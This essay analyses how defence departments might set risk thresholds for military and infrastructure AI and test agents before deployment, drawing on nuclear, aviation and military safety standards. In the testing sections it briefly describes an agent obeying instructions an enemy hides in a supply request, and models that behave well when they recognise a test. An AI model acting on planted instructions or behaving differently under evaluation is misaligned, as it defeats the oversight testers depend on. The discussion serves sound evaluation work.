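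Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation also defeats its own purpose. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and bypass it in the field. They also worry that operators will defer too much to a model that writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. Both problems can occur, because people who don't know when a tool fails will trust it too much in some cases and too little in others.

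How much this matters depends on how strong the distrust is. Suppose 30% of the intended users would rely on a tool fielded immediately, and 80% would rely on it after three months of testing. The tested tool would overtake the untested one in total use 4.8 months after the untested one was fielded. If 70% would rely on the untested tool, catching up would take two years, and the department would have replaced the model several times by then.

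Kane and Chaudhry give no figures for how often operators bypass AI. The popularity of GenAI.mil suggests people are happy to use quickly deployed tools for some purposes, but it doesn't show they would trust one to choose a target. The Chinese units that kept new equipment in storage are a closer example, but PLA Daily blamed poor training and limited technical knowledge more than rushed testing.

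The argument about capacity is better supported. Waiving a rule doesn't supply the engineers, computers or testers that a department needs to use AI widely. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 repeated the demand for new models within a month and made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not fund assurance or make any office responsible for it. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven projects. The department had announced the launch of Agent Network in June, so it had slightly more to show than they suggest.

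### The race as a game

Even a state that sees the danger of fielding untested systems may feel that it has no choice. A simple game between two states, A and B, shows when it is right. Each has a new AI system and can either field it now or test it first. If both test, each scores 0. The other payoffs, which are invented, have three parts:

- If only one state fields its system early, it gains an advantage a, and the other state loses the same amount.
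- A state that fields an untested system loses c through its own failures, such as strikes on its own troops.
- Each untested system also costs both states w, through the risk of an accidental war.

With a at 4 and both c and w at 1, the scores are as follows, with A's first:

| | B tests first | B fields now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| A fields now | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B tests, A scores 2 by fielding and 0 by testing. If B fields, A scores −3 by fielding and −5 by testing. A therefore does better by fielding, no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. So both field and score −3, although both would have scored 0 if they had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies face when they consider slowing down.

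It isn't inevitable, though. When B tests, A gains a − c − w by fielding instead of testing. When B fields, A's gain is (−c − 2w) − (−a − w), which also comes to a − c − w. Fielding first is therefore the better choice only if a is greater than c + w. Several changes would reverse the result:

| Change | A's gain from fielding now |
|---|---|
| None | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
| Testing takes a quarter of the time, so the early advantage is a quarter as large | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
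| The untested system works so poorly that its advantage is only 1.5 | 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 |
| The state's own failures cost 4 | 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 |
| Breaking an agreement to test brings a penalty of 3 | 4 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −1 |

Whenever the gain is negative, testing first is better for each state whatever the other does. A state could bring about the first of these changes alone by paying for more testers and better test ranges, without having to trust its rival or sign anything. The changes in the system's advantage and in the harm from its failures are matters of fact, and a state that has underestimated its own failures may be racing when it would do better to test.

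A penalty is harder to arrange, because each state has to believe that the other would suffer it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is to make promises publicly, so that breaking them would damage the country's reputation. They point out that this damage may look small beside what powerful AI could offer, and that a country's leaders and aims can change. An agreement to test has both problems, and it is also hard to verify because a rival can't see from outside whether a state has tested its software.

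Repetition can help if the states find a way to observe each other. Suppose they face the same choice with each new system, and that once either fields early, both do so from then on. A state that fields early gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round. Testing is then the better choice if the chance of another round is always above 40%.

Both states also have an interest in avoiding an accidental war. After CNN's report on the ship, Chinese analysts called for cooperation with the United States on AI safety (Feng 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Global Times, the state newspaper that published the article, has an obvious interest in publicising an American blunder, but the fear of accidents seems genuine. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that many Chinese defence experts worry that military AI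 could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

The main disagreement is about the size of a. Someone who thinks that falling a few months behind could end a country's independence would set it at 100 rather than 4, and no plausible penalty or harm from failure would then outweigh it. That may be reasonable for a secret search for new weapons or ciphers. It is much less plausible for an agent that drafts orders, because an early start is worth little if the agent fails in the war it was meant for. For truck schedules, c and w are close to zero, so even a small advantage justifies fielding first. A single 30-day target for all of the department's work doesn't account for these differences.

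## Risk thresholds for defence and critical infrastructure

A department that wants to use truck-scheduling software immediately but hold back an agent that drafts orders has to decide how much risk it will accept from each. Engineers have faced this problem with reactors, aircraft and weapons for decades, and they usually phrase it as "how safe is safe enough?" Testing can only estimate how often a system fails, so someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

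### Tolerance, thresholds and reasonable cost

Khlaaf and Myers West define risk tolerance as the amount of risk that a society or a person will bear. Tolerance depends on values and can be vague. A risk threshold turns it into a limit engineers can design for. For example, the public may accept that soldiers occasionally die in training flights. A rule that grounds any helicopter type with more than one fatal accident per 100,000 flying hours would be a threshold.

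Even after a system's risk falls below the threshold, engineers keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until a further reduction would cost too much for the benefit. Applying this consistently requires putting a price on safety. In 1980 an advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed spending up to $5 million for each early death averted, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Suppose a safety device had an even chance of preventing one such death over a reactor's life. Under the proposal, the operator would have to install it if it cost $2 million ($4 million per death averted), but could leave it out if it cost $10 million ($20 million per death averted).

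A threshold can limit individual risk (the yearly chance that a particular person dies) or societal risk (the chance of an event that kills many people). A machine that kills one person every year and one that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years cause the same number of deaths on average. The NRC's advisers gave somewhat more weight to the rare large accident. An army that used one AI model everywhere would also have reason to give such accidents more weight, because every copy would share the same faults.

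### Starr's limits for nuclear power

In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Chauncey Starr (1981) proposed both the upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a much lower target for designers. He knew that estimates of accident probabilities could be badly wrong. If engineers designed a plant to the lower target, its real risk would probably stay below the upper limit even if their calculations were some way off.

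The abstract gives the lower target as both 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year, which is 0.01 deaths per million people, and 0.1 deaths per million. Khlaaf and Myers West repeat this inconsistency from the abstract. Starr probably meant the smaller figure. Solomon and Nelson (1982) took the target to be 10⁻⁸ in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, and Starr also described it as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which gives 10⁻⁸ if that risk is one in a million a year.

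In a town of 50,000 people near a reactor, the upper limit would allow an average of five deaths a year, and the lower target one death in 2,000 years. Solomon and Nelson worried that this 10,000-fold gap might cancel the benefit of having a number. A plant could be 1,000 times as dangerous as its designers intended and still be within the limit. A wide margin makes more sense for a frontier model, whose failure rate in a new setting is very hard to estimate, but only if the developer aims for the lower figure.

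Many others proposed risk criteria besides Starr. Solomon and Nelson reviewed about 90 and found little consensus. Proposed limits on the risk of a reactor core melting ranged from about one melt in 220 years of operation to one in two million years. Estimates for the reactors then running were between one in 1,250 years and one in 2,500, so they passed some criteria and failed others. Equally plausible arguments could lead to limits that differed by orders of magnitude.

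In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for a two-year trial. One was that reactor accidents should raise the risk of sudden accidental death by no more than 0.1% for an average person living within a mile of the plant. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the reactor could add an annual risk of one in two million. The commission set a similar 0.1% goal for cancer deaths among people within 50 miles, and issued its final policy in 1986.

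Khlaaf and Myers West present nuclear power as a precedent for setting thresholds through democratic deliberation. The history of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports them on the process. The commission held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published draft goals for comment, and tried them out before making them final. The history gives much less support to the idea that thresholds were set before reactors were approved. For years, regulators approved reactors on the basis that they posed "no undue risk", without quantifying the remaining risk. Nobody had a method for calculating it until 1975. Work on numerical goals began in earnest only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and took seven years.

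The 1983 goals also left out sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring its risk. Military AI has the same problem. An agent might fail on one document in a million in ordinary use, but that rate means little if an enemy can find that document and send it repeatedly. A department therefore needs separate conditions that address the risk of compromise, such as keeping an agent off networks where it could do irreversible harm, however low its measured failure rate.

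### The American military standard

The US armed forces already have a general method for deciding which risks to accept. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, requires engineers to list a system's hazards and rate each one for severity and probability. These are the main criteria for severity:

| Severity | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more |
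| Critical | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | A lesser injury, or a loss below $100,000 |

Engineers then look up the level of risk in a matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
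| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least medium risk unless the designers eliminate it. Under the standard, they cannot claim to have eliminated it on the basis of training or warnings.

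The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under a department instruction from 2015, a programme manager could accept low and medium risks. A serious risk had to go to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and a high risk to the head of acquisition for the service or agency. A representative of the system's users must also agree to any serious or high risk. All this must happen before the system exposes anyone to the hazard. If the risk later proves greater than expected, someone must accept it again.

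So the American armed forces are already familiar with the principle of deciding before integration. But the standard sets no maximum level of risk, and a senior enough official can accept a high one. It makes sure that a particular person has knowingly accepted the danger, which is useful after an accident like the strike in Minab, when outsiders try to find out who decided what.

The highest severity category begins at a single death and has no upper limit, which is a weakness when it is applied to AI. A planning agent that might send one truck over a cliff and a chatbot that might start a war with China would both count as catastrophic. A department can use its own version of the tables with formal approval, and it would probably need to add at least one category for agents on command networks.

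The standard's ranking of protections is more directly useful. Designing the hazard out ranks first, followed by design changes that make it less likely or less severe, devices that interrupt an accident, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. For the summarising agent, the best protection would be to have no connection to the command network. Telling officers to read its draft orders carefully would rank last, and experience with automation bias suggests that this ranking is right.

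The Department of Defense also recognised in 2012 that probabilities don't work well for software. It called the probability of a single software function failing "difficult at best" to determine, and said historical data cannot supply it. Engineers therefore rate software by how much control it has. The highest category covers software that controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to intervene safely. A lower category covers software that only informs an operator's decisions, and the lowest covers software with no effect on safety. These categories suit a missile launcher better than a planning agent, which gives orders to people rather than to hardware.

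The more control the software has, and the worse the possible accident, the more work its developers must do. For software with full control over something that could kill, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If they leave any of this out, the programme manager must record a high risk and either pay for the missing work or ask someone to accept the risk.

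Frontier models fit this standard badly. Engineers can analyse the code that runs a neural network, but this reveals little about what the network has learned. Anyone who applied the standard strictly would have to treat a frontier model in full control of a lethal system as a high risk, however well it did in tests. That seems a sensible default, because it treats missing evidence as a reason for concern. But it may not survive the current push for speed. The 2015 requirement to use the standard came from a department instruction rather than a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it.

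The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), makes limited changes to the 2012 text. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, engineers must now include hazards from AI, autonomy and autonomous weapons in the assessment. This requirement leaves open how to estimate the probability that a model will fail.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who design protective systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, often use numerical targets called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range for how often the system may fail when someone needs it. Khlaaf and Myers West give these figures:

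| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose a power grid uses an AI component to detect dangerous overloads and disconnect the line before the fault spreads. Overloads happen twice a year, and each would cause a deadly blackout if nothing stopped it. The regulator will tolerate one such blackout in 1,000 years. If p is the probability that the component fails when an overload occurs, then

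2 × p ≤ 1/1,000

so p can be at most 0.05%, which is in the range for SIL 3. The component has to stop 1,999 of every 2,000 overloads.

Now suppose the grid also has a conventional relay that disconnects the line if the AI doesn't, and that the relay fails 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, a blackout requires both failures, and the limit becomes

2 × p × 0.01 ≤ 1/1,000

Adding a simple backup raises the AI component's allowed failure rate 100-fold, to 5%, without any change to the model. That rate corresponds to only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. This is why engineers set the threshold for the whole system and then work out what each part must achieve.

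The benefit depends on the failures being independent. If the AI and the relay both read the same sensor, and the sensor fails in 0.1% of overloads, that fault alone causes twice as many blackouts as the regulator allows, and a better model would not prevent them. Two AI models that check each other may have a similar problem if their developers trained them on much the same data.

The component could also raise a false alarm and disconnect a healthy line, which the probability of failure on demand doesn't include. If the AI checks the grid once a second, it makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so one false alarm per million checks would disconnect a line more than 30 times a year. The grid therefore needs a separate limit for false alarms, and tightening one limit may make the other harder to meet.

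Air defence has the same trade-off, with worse consequences. If each of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war had passed one Patriot battery once, a system that mistook friendly aircraft for missiles 0.01% of the time would have made about four errors. That rate, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, would be excellent for a shutdown valve needed twice a year but may be far too high for a system that has to classify thousands of friendly aircraft.

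### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers mostly use a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. This is a level of model ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. For instance, a company might promise to tighten its security once a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that these are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and not risk thresholds, which concern how much harm a particular system may cause in a particular use. They compare risk thresholds with aviation certification, in which regulators approve a specific aircraft design against requirements for its type, not "vehicles" in general. Likewise, a model's score on puzzles or other general tasks is poor evidence that it is fit for command and control.

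They also object to how developers use the term "safety case". In traditional engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting, judged against a limit that someone else has already set. They argue that in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the safety case also sets the limit. They find other developers' claims too vague to check. For example, a promise that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe" means little without a definition of catastrophe and a maximum probability.

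An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model has crossed a capability threshold because it can help people attack power grids. Each year 1,000 people try to use it that way, and one in ten of those who get past the safeguards causes a blackout that kills 50 people. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, an average of 50 people die each year, and if they stop 99.9%, the average is 5. Either set of safeguards might count as the "stronger" ones the developer promised. By choosing between them, the developer is in effect choosing how many deaths to accept, even if nobody has done the calculation.

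According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure the risk and leave elected institutions to decide how much of it to accept. They say that AI companies now measure the risk and also decide how much is acceptable.

Starr, however, worked at the Electric Power Research Institute when he proposed his limits in 1981, and the NRC history describes his approach as relying heavily on the nuclear industry's economic interest in safety. An industry association and a reactor company also proposed numbers. These industry proposals did no obvious harm, because a public regulator had the final say. AI companies' thresholds have so much influence today partly because most governments have not set their own. That supports the call for democratic thresholds, but it isn't a reason for companies to stop publishing theirs.

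Developers can reasonably answer the technical part of the argument by pointing out that a general-purpose model has no single use for which anyone could set a failure rate. The same model may suggest recipes and draft supply orders. Its failure rate depends on the prompt, the tools, the documents it reads and the person who checks its work, and the developer may know none of these when it releases the model. But the developer can measure what the model is able to do. If the model can't help with an attack on a power grid at all, the risk of that kind of misuse is close to zero whoever uses it.

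Khlaaf and Myers West also say that safety depends on context and that trying to assess it "in general" is intractable, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that nobody should use general evaluations to justify a specific military use. The two positions are compatible if developers use capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model and how to protect it, and buyers set a risk threshold for each use. A defence ministry can set one because it knows what the agent will do, which network it will join and who could die.

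A low capability score can rule out some dangers, but capability tests can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable when scores are high. The planning staff would be mistaken to accept "below the developer's threshold for dangerous capabilities" as evidence that an agent's orders will be correct, because an agent that performs badly on biology tests could still send ammunition to the wrong valley.

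### Comparing AI with human error

Khlaaf and Myers West reject the threshold many people would choose, which is whether an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the people who do the job now. This comparison did not come up in Starr's methods, which dealt with things like reactors that no human worker could replace. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways from people, so it should be treated like other safety-critical machines even when it does human work. They also point to research on self-driving cars, where misleading figures for human performance have helped to excuse unreliable systems.

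Average error rates can mislead. Suppose 100 substations each have a human operator with a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake in a storm. On average, one operator makes a mistake per storm, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same storm is less than one in ten million. If the operators are replaced with copies of an AI model that all fail together, but only in one storm in 200, the average falls by half, to 0.5 mistakes per storm. But a grid that could easily cope with one or two failed substations would lose all 100 once every 200 storms.

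Departments should still compare a system's error rate with that of human analysts. If tired analysts pick the wrong building in 2% of cases and a well-tested system would do so in 1%, a department that rejected the system for missing a limit of 0.1% would be choosing the more dangerous option. The American strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 show that relying on people is not safe by default.

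Nuclear regulators also made this kind of comparison. One of the NRC's goals in 1983 was for nuclear plants to pose a risk to society comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways to generate electricity. Its advisers had earlier estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed the bottom of that range, 10, as the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power, and fewer than two as the goal.

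The comparison with people works best as one condition among several. A department could require an AI system to make fewer serious mistakes than the staff it would replace, and also limit the chance of many mistakes at once. If neither the staff nor the system meets the absolute limit, the department has to decide whether the work is necessary. If it is, the safer of the two should do it while engineers continue to reduce the risk. The comparison also has to be with people who have enough time and information, because a human reviewer who gets 20 seconds per target sets a very low standard.

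### Civilian power, water and transport

Operators of civilian infrastructure face a similar decision. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. They advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a use needs AI, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and ensure that systems can fail safely. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in these settings.

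This resembles the top protection on the military standard's list, because controlling a pump without AI is the surest way to remove the AI hazard. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no general failure rate that an AI component must meet. An operator who wanted one would have to derive it for the specific plant, as in the grid example.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents would count, but one that only protects against cyberattacks would not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

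The Act became law in August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The delay illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, since operators can keep installing AI before the details of the rules are settled.

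The Act does not contain a numerical threshold either. Providers must reduce risks until they can judge what remains to be "acceptable", which leaves companies partly to decide how much risk is acceptable, as Khlaaf and Myers West fear. A general law could hardly set one number for both traffic lights and gas pipelines, but sector regulators could set one for each. The Act also excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI controller built solely for the power supply of a European army's bases would therefore not have to meet the duties that apply to a civilian utility.

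## Testing a system against the threshold before it is connected

The AI Act leaves it to a European army to determine whether the AI controller for its bases' power supply is safe enough. Armed forces usually do this through test and evaluation, a defence ministry's formal process for checking that a system meets its specification and works in its intended setting.

For example, the logistics agent drafts 10,000 supply orders a year, and its commander will accept at most one serious error a year reaching a unit. Before anyone connects the agent to the network that carries these orders, testers have to turn that limit into something they can measure.

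### Intended use and hazards

Testers begin with a description of the job that is specific enough to test, such as "Draft fuel, food and ammunition orders for one division from three named databases, for an officer to read and send" rather than "Help with logistics." A specific description also makes clear which later changes would need a new test.

The description has to cover every part of the system that uses AI. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of military testing, warns of "hidden AI" that users and testers may not know about. For instance, a route planner sold as ordinary software could contain a neural network, and testers who checked only the planner's code would learn little about how the network behaves. CNAS recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose such components.

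Next, testers list what could go wrong. The agent might send ammunition to the wrong valley, obey an instruction an enemy has hidden in a supply request, or lose its connection halfway through an order. They then need a measure for each hazard. "Reliable" could mean that quantities are within 5% of what the unit requested and that the destination matches the unit's latest reported position. CNAS wants operators to help choose these measures early, because mistakes are easiest to correct then and a good technical score may not mean good performance in the field.

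### Representative trials and benchmarks

In a representative trial, the agent does the actual job on cases like those it will meet in use, in roughly the same proportions. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, as the naval officer Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. Without that separation, a model could pass by reproducing answers from its training data.

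This rule is hard to apply to a frontier model because its training data includes much of the public internet, and its developer may not disclose exactly what that data contains. The safest test cases are ones the department wrote after the model's training ended and has never published.

Testers can't collect cases from a war that hasn't happened, so they also need simulations. CNAS recommends giving them common, validated simulation tools, which could include shared models of an enemy's behaviour. Each programme would then not have to build its own, though a mistake in a shared simulator would give everyone who used it wrong results.

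General benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers can run on any model, are a cheap way to reject weak candidates before the expensive trials. They can also show that a new version is worse at something. But they don't measure the failure rate the commander needs. A model that solves 95% of a benchmark's programming problems might get 99.99% of supply orders right, or only 80%.

### Adversarial trials

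Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. If a red team gets the agent to misdirect one convoy, it has proved that the weakness exists, and it may have found in an afternoon what random test cases would take years to reveal.

It's harder to know what to conclude when a red team finds nothing. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of finding a particular weakness in a week. If five teams try independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But teams that have read the same research tend to try the same attacks, so five teams may be little more likely to find it than one. An enemy may also have years to look. A red-team report is therefore much more useful if it gives the team's hours, skills and access as well as its findings.

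Courtney recommends making adversarial security tests part of operational testing, so that testers attack the system while it does its job. The department may not eliminate certain red teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

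### Trials with human operators

The commander's limit applies to errors that reach units, so testers have to evaluate the agent and the officer together. They can plant errors in the draft orders and count how many the officer catches under wartime workloads and deadlines. An officer who catches 90% of the errors with ten minutes per order may catch far fewer with one minute.

Officers also know they are being watched during a test, so they probably read more carefully than they would in routine work six months later. Airports deal with this by occasionally inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners check during normal work. A logistics staff could plant errors in the same way, provided that something stopped the false orders from going out.

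### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent fails at a true rate p and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, testers find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

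p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. The last column of this table assumes that an officer needs ten minutes to check each result:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

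If the logistics agent is to send its own orders, the commander's limit puts it in the bottom row. The test would need as many orders as the staff handles in three years, and one person would take about two and a half years to check them. A program could check some things much faster, such as whether a destination matches a unit's position, but it could not check whether an order made sense.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 trials. A short test can therefore reject a good system. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If testers instead plan 4,750 trials and allow one failure, the same agent passes about 92% of the time.

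Testers have to choose the test plan beforehand and count every attempt. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test by luck. If its supplier can submit it up to ten times, making a trivial change each time, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%.

Changing the design can save more work than speeding up the tests. In the power grid example, the AI component working alone could be allowed to fail in at most 0.05% of overloads, and showing that it met this limit would take 6,000 trials without a failure. With an independent relay as a backup, the limit rose to 5%, which would take only 60 such trials.

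### Updates, missing cases and test-aware models

The 3/n bound applies only to the version tested. If testers can run 100 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 30 days, and a supplier that updates its model monthly will replace it just as they finish. Pooling results from different versions limits only their average failure rate. If twelve monthly versions each pass 250 trials, the 3,000 clean trials limit that average to about 0.1%, but the newest version has passed only 250, so its own bound is 1.2%.

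Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for this testing. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that President Trump's memorandum of 5 June requires contract clauses preventing companies from materially modifying AI systems that national security agencies rely on. A department willing to use a slightly older model could use these clauses to keep a tested version in place while it tests the next one.

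Unrepresentative trials are a more serious problem, because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose a share s of the real work consists of situations that the trials left out, and the agent fails in those at an unknown rate q. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

(1 − s) × 3/n + s × q

If the tests miss 1% of the situations the agent will face (s = 1%) and the agent always fails in them, the upper bound on its failure rate after 3,000 trials without a failure is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. After a million such trials, it would still be just over 1%. For a logistics agent tested in peacetime, the missing 1% might be the days when an enemy has cut the main road.

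Very similar trials also provide less evidence. If testers make 3,000 cases by writing ten versions of each of 300 supply requests, and the agent gets all ten versions of a request right or all ten wrong, they have in effect only 300 trials and a bound of 1%.

Evaluation awareness weakens the bound in another way. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of the trials, then only the other trials provide evidence about its normal behaviour. The bound becomes

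3 / (n × (1 − r))

With r at 80%, testers need 15,000 clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and with r at 99% they need 300,000. They also can't measure r precisely. As a partial remedy, they can run the agent on the staff's live requests while people continue to write the real orders, then compare the two sets of orders. These trials look much more like ordinary work because the requests are real, although the agent might notice that its orders are never carried out.

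None of these calculations covers a deliberate attack, for which testers need the red team's findings.

### The safety case

The results now have to support the conclusion that the agent is acceptably safe for this job. Testers set out the argument in a safety case, which American testers usually call an "assurance case". For the logistics agent, with an officer reading every draft, it might make these claims:

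| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent makes a serious error in at most 1 draft in 1,000 | 3,000 clean trials |
| The officer misses at most 1 error in 10 | 30 planted errors, all caught |
| The agent cannot send an order itself | Engineers' inspection of its permissions |

With 10,000 orders a year, at most 10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 serious error a year would reach a unit, which meets the commander's limit. The first two bounds each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the commander can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Clearing the agent to send orders alone would take ten times as many trials.

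Setting out the argument like this also makes it easier to challenge. A critic could point out that the planted errors may have been more obvious than the agent's own, or that the officer's attention will drift. The testers would learn from either objection what to do next.

The American armed forces don't agree on how much evidence an assurance case needs. According to Courtney, each service sets its own standards for sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests. If the Air Force certified an AI system that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's case. The Navy should certainly run new trials, because ships differ from aircraft, but with a common standard it would know which of the Air Force's results it could trust.

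Britain has long required safety cases for military equipment in general. Under its Defence Standard 00-56, a safety case must argue that the whole system is safe for a given use in a given environment, whereas the American military standard deals with hazards one by one. In British military aviation, a named "duty holder" is personally responsible for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies alongside its existing safety rules.

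British experience also shows how a safety case can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage the people writing them to look for danger. Staff writing a safety case for the summarising agent after its good year would be tempted to make the same assumption about its safety.

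### The decision and what follows it

The commander should compare the threshold with the upper bound on the agent's failure rate, not with the number of failures in the trials. An agent with no failures in 300 trials has an upper bound of 1%, so it hasn't met a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The commander could order more trials, approve the agent for a narrower job, or refuse it.

American forces also need the usual security approval for the network, known as an "authority to operate". Courtney reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer, so the 12 to 18 months that others describe may not be typical. The Army needs a separate assessment before moving a system from its office network to devices in the field, which is slow but accounts for the change in setting.

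Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is piloting AI agents to automate parts of this process. The agents could save people from typing long compliance documents, but they won't do much for safety if they only describe trials that nobody has run.

After approval, real use provides more evidence as long as someone checks the results. The staff can decide beforehand what would make them withdraw permission. If the logistics agent's true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of four or more serious errors in 1,000 drafts would be only about 2%, so four errors would be a good reason to stop and investigate. The staff would need to repeat the relevant trials after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its access.

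Lessons from one project can also improve the tests for the next. But an April 2026 review of 13 AI purchases, including some by the Department of Defense, found that key agencies weren't systematically collecting such lessons, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

### A review of ten American projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran, has examined how closely the Department of Defense follows its own guidance on AI. For its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten included the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and two intelligence agencies, and their projects included target recognition and AI agents.

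GAO compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets that the department adopted in 2021, which encourage oversight, verification and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
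- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first result is less alarming than it sounds, because a team that has identified risks has at least begun work on hazards. The four teams that reported no risks may be more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or at a very early stage. The third result matters more for a department that plans to correct its AI after putting it into use.

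Ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers predate Hegseth's January strategy. Alissa Czyz, the review's director, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and aren't binding rules.

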